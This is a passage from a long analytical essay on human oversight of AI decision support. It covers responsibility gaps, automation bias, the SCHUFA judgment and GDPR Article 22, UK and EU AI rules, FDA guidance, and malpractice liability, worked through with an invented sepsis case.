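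The first half of this argument fits the sepsis case well, because a doctor, a nurse, a hospital and a developer all contributed to the harm. The second half is less satisfying, because a patient who nearly died as a result of other people's arrangements still has a reasonable complaint, even when nobody is a fitting target for it. Matthias could reply that a complaint without a fitting target is what he meant by a gap.

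*Find the Gap* gives a better reason for doubt. People often act with incomplete knowledge and imperfect control, and if that were enough to remove responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, the paper argues that holding each other responsible is justified because it helps people become more responsible. The patient's anger does some good if it leads the doctor to ask about allergies in future, even if she lacked full knowledge this time.

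That defence works only when the person can do better. An insurance doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, however much they are criticised. If the aim is to improve conduct, the criticism should go mainly to whoever set the pace of work.

Himmelreich (2019) denies the gap for a different reason. He argues that its proponents wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and defends the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. By extension, a hospital's managers could be responsible for an AI's mistakes because they chose to install it and decided how many patients each doctor would see. This seems right where managers could have learned of the danger, but a high position alone can't make someone blameworthy for an error that nobody could have foreseen.

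A related argument is that AI may make it easier to hold people responsible. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US military study centre, points out that human decisions in war have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. A commander's superiors can use those records as evidence against him. But the records would need to cover the commander's reasoning too. A log showing that the sepsis program read the allergy field and skipped the letter would explain the program's error but not show whether the doctor thought about allergies before she signed.

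Peter Königs takes a middle position, accepting that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but arguing that these need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this position is incoherent, because a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply depends heavily on what the words mean. In practice, what people have lost matters. The executive in the elevator may be content if someone pays for the missed meeting and adjusts the software. The sepsis patient may also want someone to admit that they should have asked her a simple question.

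### The dilemma of deference

So far, the doctor's fault has been checking too little. But suppose she knows the AI is more reliable than she is. Then she seems justified in following it and reckless in overriding it, yet if she always follows it, her signature adds nothing.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the case for deferring can be. Suppose there are two options, the AI is right in 98% of cases, the doctor is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

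- The AI is right and the doctor is wrong in 14.7% of cases (0.98 × 0.15).
- The doctor is right and the AI is wrong in 1.7% of cases (0.02 × 0.85).

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 90% of the time (14.7 out of 16.4). A doctor who knew this and still acted on her own opinion would be taking a risk with the patient that she could not easily justify. But if she always deferred, her patients would get exactly the same treatment as if a machine signed every order automatically.

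The dilemma is weaker when the AI is only slightly better than the doctor. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, it is right in about 61% of disagreements, so a doctor who overrides it will often be wrong, but overriding it is hardly reckless.

#### Private information

The best solution is for the doctor to find information the AI lacks. The 98% is an average over all patients. If the patient says that penicillin once nearly killed her, the average is no longer a good guide to her case, and the doctor is clearly right to override the AI. Airlines already accept exceptions of this kind. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots normally defer to their collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they may overrule it if, for example, the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system.

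A doctor who talks to the patient is looking for cases where the 98% doesn't apply, which rechecking the same test results wouldn't help her find. Talking to the patient can make her signature worthwhile even if she overrides the AI only a few times a year.

Not every executor can do this. A doctor who sees only the image the AI has already analysed has little private information to contribute. Hunches are also hard to assess. A doctor who feels something is wrong with a patient may have noticed a real sign she can't put into words, or she may just be tired. To know how much weight to give the feeling, she would need a record of how often such feelings had been right, and she is unlikely to have one.

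#### Choosing when to rely on the AI

A doctor could also be responsible for her earlier decision to rely on an AI, even if she can't judge each recommendation. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for choosing to settle it that way.

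The comparison with the coin is limited, however, because people who toss a coin know exactly how unreliable it is. The sepsis doctor did not know that the program ignored scanned letters, so she could not have properly accepted that risk.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore argue that users have a duty to check, before they depend on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots have to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics to do most of the checking, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make the check reasonably easy. For the sepsis doctor, the check might have meant asking what the program reads. If the hospital's training had covered this and she had ignored it, she would be much more to blame than if nobody could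 have told her.

This gives her responsibility for a policy, but it doesn't show that she made a judgement about each patient, which is what her signature on each order suggests. She may not have chosen the policy, either. If the hospital installed the program and expected everyone to use it, the choice was mostly the hospital's.

#### The hospital and the developer

The hospital and the developer are also better placed than the doctor to detect the error. A doctor might see one case like this in her career, whereas the developer could search thousands of records for allergies that appear only in scanned letters. The hospital can require a nurse to ask patients about allergies before anyone gives them penicillin.

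It can be difficult to assign responsibility fairly to designers and organisations, though. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, which discusses developers' responsibility for neural networks, asks how measures against designers could match the harm their network caused. In an organisation, many people may each have made only a small contribution. Chiodo and colleagues describe a related trade-off: when a human and a machine work through a decision together in many steps, the process becomes easier to explain, but it is harder to say who is responsible for the result.

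The doctor can still be somewhat at fault for not asking, even if the hospital's managers are seriously at fault for the way they introduced the program, because one party's blame doesn't necessarily reduce the other's.

### Deferring to a human specialist

Doctors routinely rely on other people's judgement, and we don't usually think this makes their decisions empty. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues suggests that if the doctor had phoned an infectious disease specialist who recommended the same drug, she might well have followed the advice just as readily.

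But the specialist might have asked about allergies before answering, and the doctor could have asked why he preferred that drug. Some AI systems can also ask questions and explain their recommendations, as MYCIN did in the 1970s. Current language models can answer follow-up questions at length, but a fluent explanation may not make their mistakes easier to spot.

The more important difference is that, after something goes wrong, the specialist can explain himself to the patient, apologise, and change how he gives advice. His professional body can also discipline him, which is one of the forms of accountability that Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Let Me Take Over*. The specialist takes on responsibility for his advice when the doctor defers to him, but if she defers to the AI, nobody takes on that responsibility unless the hospital or the developer agrees to.

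A specialist's explanation may also be wrong, since people often don't know why they reached a conclusion. The comparison still holds, because he owes the patient an honest attempt at an explanation and she can resent him if he refuses.

Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may be appropriate for some machines, and Christian List has proposed treating certain AI systems like group agents, such as companies. But unlike a company, the sepsis program has no money to compensate the people it harms and no members who can change its policies.

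### Blame, answers and repair

People disagree about the responsibility gap partly because they use "responsible" to mean several things. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a classification that separates culpability (who deserves blame) from accountability (whether anyone can trace and explain what happened). A third kind is the duty to repair the harm. Someone who ratifies a recommendation may have one of these without the others.

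**Blame** depends most on control and knowledge, so it varies most from one executor to another. The sepsis doctor deserves some blame because she could have asked the patient. A doctor who chooses to sign denials without opening the files may deserve more, because he knows he hasn't looked. A health worker who can't read X-rays and has no other evidence about a patient may deserve none for following a wrong score.

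**Answerability** is less demanding. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's view that it is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. People can owe an explanation even when they turn out to have a complete excuse. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard argues that demanding answers is a way to find out who is responsible.

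The sepsis doctor can explain what she saw, why she signed, and why she did not ask about allergies. But if the patient asks why the AI's treatment included that drug, the doctor can only report what the AI recommended and add any reasons she thinks of afterwards. So she can answer for her own conduct but not fully for the treatment. Someone at the hospital who understands the AI would have to explain the rest, and the patient needs to know who that is.

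**Repair** depends least on fault. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies often spread the cost through taxes and insurance. Who must legally pay for a mistaken recommendation is a separate question, but much of the repair isn't financial. The doctor can treat the reaction, tell the patient what happened, enter the allergy where the program will read it, and report the failure so that the developer can look for other patients at risk. Even if the health worker deserves no blame for wrongly sending home a man with tuberculosis, she can call him back, apologise, arrange a sputum test, and warn the people he lives with.

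## When does the law count an approval as a human decision?

Whether a legal rule applies to an AI system often depends on whether a person made the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. US law exempts some medical software from regulation because a professional is supposed to think about its advice before acting on it. An organisation can therefore change which rules it has to follow by adding a person to sign off on decisions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review in the UK helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated".

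Legislators and courts have drawn the line in several places between two extremes. Counting every signature as a human decision would let an organisation escape the restrictions on automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". But if a signature counted only when the person had worked through the case from the beginning, many ordinary uses of computers would become automated decisions.

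### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The rule is stricter for health data, which an organisation can use in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

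The word "solely" seems to exclude under-the-loop support, because a human acts in every case. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this less certain in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. When the regional data protection commissioner declined to act, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be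 an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, and the CJEU went through them in turn:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.
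3. **It must significantly affect the person.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. This placed the decision at the moment the computer produced the score, so the CJEU did not have to examine how carefully anyone at the bank had considered the score. The court left open whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision.

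The CJEU also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. The patient in the sepsis case would have the same trouble if she asked her doctor why the AI had chosen a penicillin.

The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and according to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law provided one.

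#### How far the judgment reaches

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same software could therefore count as making automated decisions for one customer but not for another. The first condition for under-the-loop support, that the recommendation settles most cases, similarly depends on how people use the system.

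By that standard, the Polish unemployment profiles would probably have counted as decisions, since clerks overruled fewer than one in 100. The Allegheny child-welfare score probably wouldn't, since workers had investigated most of the high-scoring calls before the tool existed. The CJEU set no percentage, and it relied on how often a refusal followed a low score. That could overstate the score's influence if banks would have turned down many of the same people anyway.

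It is less clear whether the judgment covers the sepsis program. The doctor drew strongly on its recommendation, and the effect on the patient was serious. But the CJEU was worried about the loophole created when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A hospital that runs its own program is a single organisation, and the patient can demand an explanation from it directly. If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would need a suitable law or the patient's explicit consent, which may be hard to get from someone with a high fever.

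Enforcement is easier when no human took part. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a fine against an online platform whose system deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human assessment. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, and the company can still appeal. This appears to be the €825 million fine against Uber that Rijo (2026) connects with Article 22 in *Explaining automated decision-making*. *Automated Decision-Making* also gives its lawyers' opinion that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough human involvement, but this case did not decide that question.

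### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature is not enough by itself. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

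The Act also usually lets an organisation make automated decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data. If the sepsis doctor worked in Britain and her signature did not count as meaningful involvement, the hospital could be breaking the law even though a qualified doctor had signed every order.

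For most other decisions, people get the safeguards only if no human was meaningfully involved. This gives organisations an incentive to avoid providing the safeguards by describing their clerks as real decision-makers, and the people they decide about may have no easy way to show that the description is wrong.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. An analyst who approves every recommendation after one second has had that opportunity, so the decisions would count as human under this rule, but probably not under the rule for a bank or a benefits office.

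In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the general test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the draft says that reviewers should have the training to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers work before there is any real case to decide. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, adds that the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

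The sepsis doctor had the authority and acted before the nurse gave the drug. But she would fail on understanding, because she did not know that the program ignored scanned letters. Many well-meaning reviewers could fail in the same way, because their employers never told them what the software leaves out.

This guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026. It also reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO had planned to finish the guidance in the summer, but in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

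### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 depends much less on who makes the final decision. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and screening job applicants, and a system can be high-risk even if a human formally decides. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it only prepares a file, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people. An under-the-loop system could hardly qualify for it, because its recommendation settles most cases. Targeting systems such as Lavender are outside the Act, which does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

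Article 14 applies to providers, mainly the companies that develop these systems. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
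- stop it safely.

The sepsis program would do well on the fourth point, because the doctor can dismiss the recommendation. It would do badly on the first unless the provider had made clear that the program doesn't read scanned documents.

Article 14's mention of automation bias is unusual in legislation, but awareness of the bias may do little to reduce it. The students in Skitka's flight experiments knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider could satisfy this requirement with a warning that has very little effect.

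Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They also have to monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a system on the high-risk list helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that the system is being used. If this duty had applied to the Polish job centres, it would have helped people who didn't know how the computer had sorted them.

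Neither article specifies how much time a person must have for each case, or how many cases one person may handle. A regulator could argue that a doctor with eleven other patients lacks the "necessary support", but the wording is vague enough that others could easily disagree.

Baum and Laux argue that the GDPR and the AI Act require different things of the human. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human contribution that the process cannot do without, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the process. A compulsory signature could therefore keep a decision outside Article 22 and still not satisfy Article 14. Chiodo and colleagues criticise both articles for not distinguishing between the many ways of involving a human. For example, a doctor might be able to replace the drug in an order, or only to sign or dismiss the order.

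These duties are not yet in effect. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems on the high-risk list, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is now 2 August 2028. Sepsis software would probably belong to this later group, as a medical device.

### When medical software escapes regulation

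In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a decision-support program depends partly on what the professional is supposed to do with its advice. Congress changed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act in 2016 so that such software is not a medical device if it meets all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E). The FDA explains how it reads them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding. Applied to the invented sepsis program, they give this result:

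| Condition, in short | Does the sepsis program meet it? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from medical equipment | Probably, if it uses occasional readings of pulse and temperature. A continuous feed from a monitor would fail |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Yes |
| It supports a health professional or gives recommendations | No. It gives one specific diagnosis and one specific treatment |
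| It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | No. The screen shows two lines and no sources, and the decision is urgent |

The guidance's examples of regulated devices also include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert. The developer would therefore have to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices, which can include getting clearance or approval before selling the software. The separate alert that warns a doctor when a prescription conflicts with a recorded allergy is listed among the software that can fall outside regulation.

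#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published a new version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions Congress had never set. The FDA made the revision without seeking public comment, according to National Law Review.

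The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version required software to offer more than one option, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. A single specific recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still a device, because the guidance offers only "enforcement discretion", although Cooley describes it as exempt from the definition.

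The FDA applies the same policy to some risk scores. It would not enforce its rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and blood test results, but it would if the program predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

Another of its examples, similar to the sepsis case, is a program that recommends one specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the developer sold the drug-choosing half of the sepsis program separately, for infections that were not urgent, the FDA might well choose not to regulate it. The guidance gives no general test for when only one option is clinically appropriate, and doctors often disagree about that.

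#### Could the doctor have reviewed the basis?

Now that single recommendations are tolerated, much depends on the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the information a program uses, explaining in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing what is unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. A program built this way would have shown the sepsis doctor that the allergy field was empty, and might also have shown that it couldn't read one of the documents in the file. Either message could have prompted her to ask the patient.

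However, the American test depends on what the developer intends the software to let users do, so a program with a well-designed screen can meet it even if every doctor ignores the explanation. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the outcome depended on what the banks actually did.

The FDA assumes that nobody can review advice properly when a decision is urgent, so time-critical software always fails the fourth condition. It also claims that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. There is much more evidence of automation bias than that one article, but less evidence that urgency makes it more common, as the pathology experiment on time pressure found. The FDA's rule is easier to defend on the ground that doctors can't review an explanation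 they don't have time to read.

### Who may deny a claim?

Some US states reserve certain decisions for a professional. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

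This would cover much of what ProPublica reported about Cigna. The law applies to any "software tool", so it would not help Cigna to argue that its program was too simple to be AI. It also applies to reviews that happen after treatment. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files has not considered anyone's medical history, whatever his qualifications. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. If he opens each file for ten seconds and then agrees with the software, a regulator would have to prove that he didn't really consider the patient's history.

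Other states word the rule differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Read literally, the Texas wording might prohibit an insurer's doctor from approving a denial that software recommended, since the software would have made at least part of the decision. Arizona's wording is closer to the real concern, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a director exercised independent judgment.

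These laws might not have helped the families suing UnitedHealth, because their relatives had private Medicare plans and federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

All these laws protect patients only against refusals. An insurer may let software approve a claim by itself, which makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary payment. This exception also gives insurers a reason to automate approvals and send only the doubtful cases to a doctor, who would then have more time for each.

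### Do these rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks many human oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

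Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, because they can't reliably tell good advice from bad. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt algorithms they should have rejected, because an agency can answer every complaint about errors or bias by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

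He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving the algorithm any role in the decision and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's case.

One reply is that catching errors is only part of the human's job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person may also be there to treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or be accountable for it. They want laws to specify which of these jobs the human has, so that they get the right training and powers. Chiodo and colleagues cite this work to support the view that even someone who can only stop a system plays a crucial safety role.

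Johann Laux, of Baum and Laux, accepts most of Green's evidence against human oversight but, unlike Green, sees it as a reason to regulate oversight more closely. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues that because overseers are unreliable, institutions should be designed to distrust them, as democracies do with people in power. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions, and others could challenge them.

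Green's criticism is most convincing where a human's mere presence satisfies the rule, as with the UK's standard for its intelligence services. It is weaker against the SCHUFA judgment, because the score counted as a decision even though a lender had the final say. The Allegheny call workers are also evidence against the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they had time and extra information, which a law requiring only a human signature doesn't guarantee. The evidence Green demands before an agency starts using a system would have shown this difference.

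There is a good reason to keep a right to human intervention. Without a duty to involve humans, an agency might automate the whole decision, and someone wrongly refused a benefit would then have no official to persuade. But this doesn't justify treating an official who never looks at the case as the person who decided it.

Applying a rule that depends on what people really do also requires evidence that only the organisation has. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully, so a bank that claims its staff make the lending decisions should be able to show how often they depart from the score and how long they spend on each application.

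## Who is liable when the advice causes harm?

Even if the sepsis doctor's signature legally counts as a human decision, she isn't automatically liable for the harm it caused. A patient who sues a doctor usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. In the sepsis case, the duty and the injury are obvious, and causation is fairly easy to show because the patient could have mentioned her allergy if anyone had asked, so the dispute would be about the standard of care.

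### Standard care and the AI's advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out a scheme for such disputes. It asks whether the AI recommended standard care, whether the recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. The answers give eight scenarios. The patient comes to harm in four of them, when the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. Variations on the sepsis case illustrate these four:

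| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | How the patient comes to harm | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Rejects it | She gives an unusual drug, which doesn't work | Yes |
| Standard but wrong | Follows it | The usual drug causes a reaction that nobody could have foreseen | No |
| Nonstandard but right | Rejects it | The usual drug fails against a resistant infection | No |
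| Nonstandard and wrong | Follows it | An unusually high dose damages the patient's kidneys | Yes |

The last column depends only on whether the doctor gave standard care, not on what the AI advised. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore do what she would have done without the AI, and treat its advice as confirmation at most. This protects patients from the AI's stranger mistakes, but it also wastes any advice that is better than standard care, which may be the main reason for having the AI.

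The original sepsis case is harder to place. Piperacillin-tazobactam is an ordinary treatment for sepsis, which suggests the second row, but not for someone with a severe penicillin allergy. An expert witness would probably testify that competent doctors ask about allergies before giving it, and that moves the case to the fourth row. The doctor could point out that the AI recommended the drug, but this is a weak defence because she should have asked about allergies whoever suggested it.

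The answers in the table could change as doctors use AI more. If competent doctors come to rely on a particular program, following its unusual advice may become standard care, and the doctor in the fourth row would have a defence. The doctor in the third row might then be liable for ignoring the program. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues as predicting that the defence will become available well before the new liability takes hold. One reason is that American courts often protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession, even when most of their colleagues have adopted a newer practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the present as a transition in which using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

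### How potential jurors assign blame

In American malpractice trials, juries often decide whether a doctor took reasonable care, and jurors may not reason as the scheme assumes. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

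Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received:

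| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, the AI's agreement with the doctor raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, although the treatment and injury were the same with or without it. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. These potential jurors cared about standard care, as the scheme predicts, but they cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice.

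Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the pattern still holds, since US adults again rated doctors highest for accepting standard advice and lowest for rejecting it. But agreement with the AI now raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The later survey worded its question differently, so the drop doesn't prove that people have become less impressed by AI. Among German physicians, agreement with the AI mattered most when the dose was nonstandard, raising ratings by 0.76 points.

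Both studies used the same invented cancer case and asked participants to rate reasonableness, not to reach a verdict. Neither gave them opposing experts or a chance to deliberate. An experiment by Michael Bernstein's team came closer to a verdict by asking more than 1,300 people whether a radiologist was liable for missing something on a scan. In one of its two cases, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

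Some of this extra blame may be fair, because an alert gives the radiologist a reason to look again. How much of it is fair depends on how many of the AI's alerts are false, and a jury sees only the one that turned out to be right. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as nearly infallible. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

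How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* was a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the radiologist dismissed the bleed after the AI had flagged it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on display, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 did (53%). The mistake and its consequences for the patient were the same in both versions. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect itself in court, whether or not it improves diagnosis.

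### Blame for following and for rejecting

A doctor can face a lawsuit for following bad AI advice or for rejecting good advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI flags it as probably cancerous. If the specialist accepts this, the patient may have a needless and possibly harmful procedure. If he rejects it, he has to document why he decided against a biopsy, and he may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

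A patient who has an unnecessary biopsy with a reassuring result seldom has much to sue over, while a missed cancer can lead to a large claim. So the specialist has a legal reason to accept even an alert he thinks is false, at the risk of putting the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. The sepsis doctor is in a different position, because following wrong advice about a drug can be just as harmful as rejecting right advice.

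The AI's records add to the pressure. Dean Sittig, who studies the safety of health software, points out in *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* that computers document their findings thoroughly. A patient's lawyer can often find in these records a correct diagnosis that an emergency doctor ignored or never saw. A note of the doctor's own reasoning would help her defence. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and give a better reason than "the system said so". But a doctor with eleven other patients has little time to write such notes, and if her hospital asks for them only when she overrides the AI, she has even more reason to sign.

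### The few cases so far

Very few courts have considered who is liable when AI advice causes harm. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software. Some were outside medicine, and most of the programs were not AI in the current sense. The courts didn't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a simple program could affect a case about a language model.

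*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) most closely resembles the sepsis case. A heart-screening program classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The physicians followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave physicians the final decision.

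No published malpractice judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a doctor was negligent in following or rejecting an AI's recommendation. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues used invented negligence cases partly because real ones were scarce. But Sokol reported that month that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict is also pending, but its surviving claims are about contracts, not malpractice.

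The small number of cases doesn't show that AI rarely harms patients. Malpractice claims take years, many end in settlements that set no precedent, and a patient who doesn't know that an AI was involved can't mention it in her claim.

### Suing the developer in the United States

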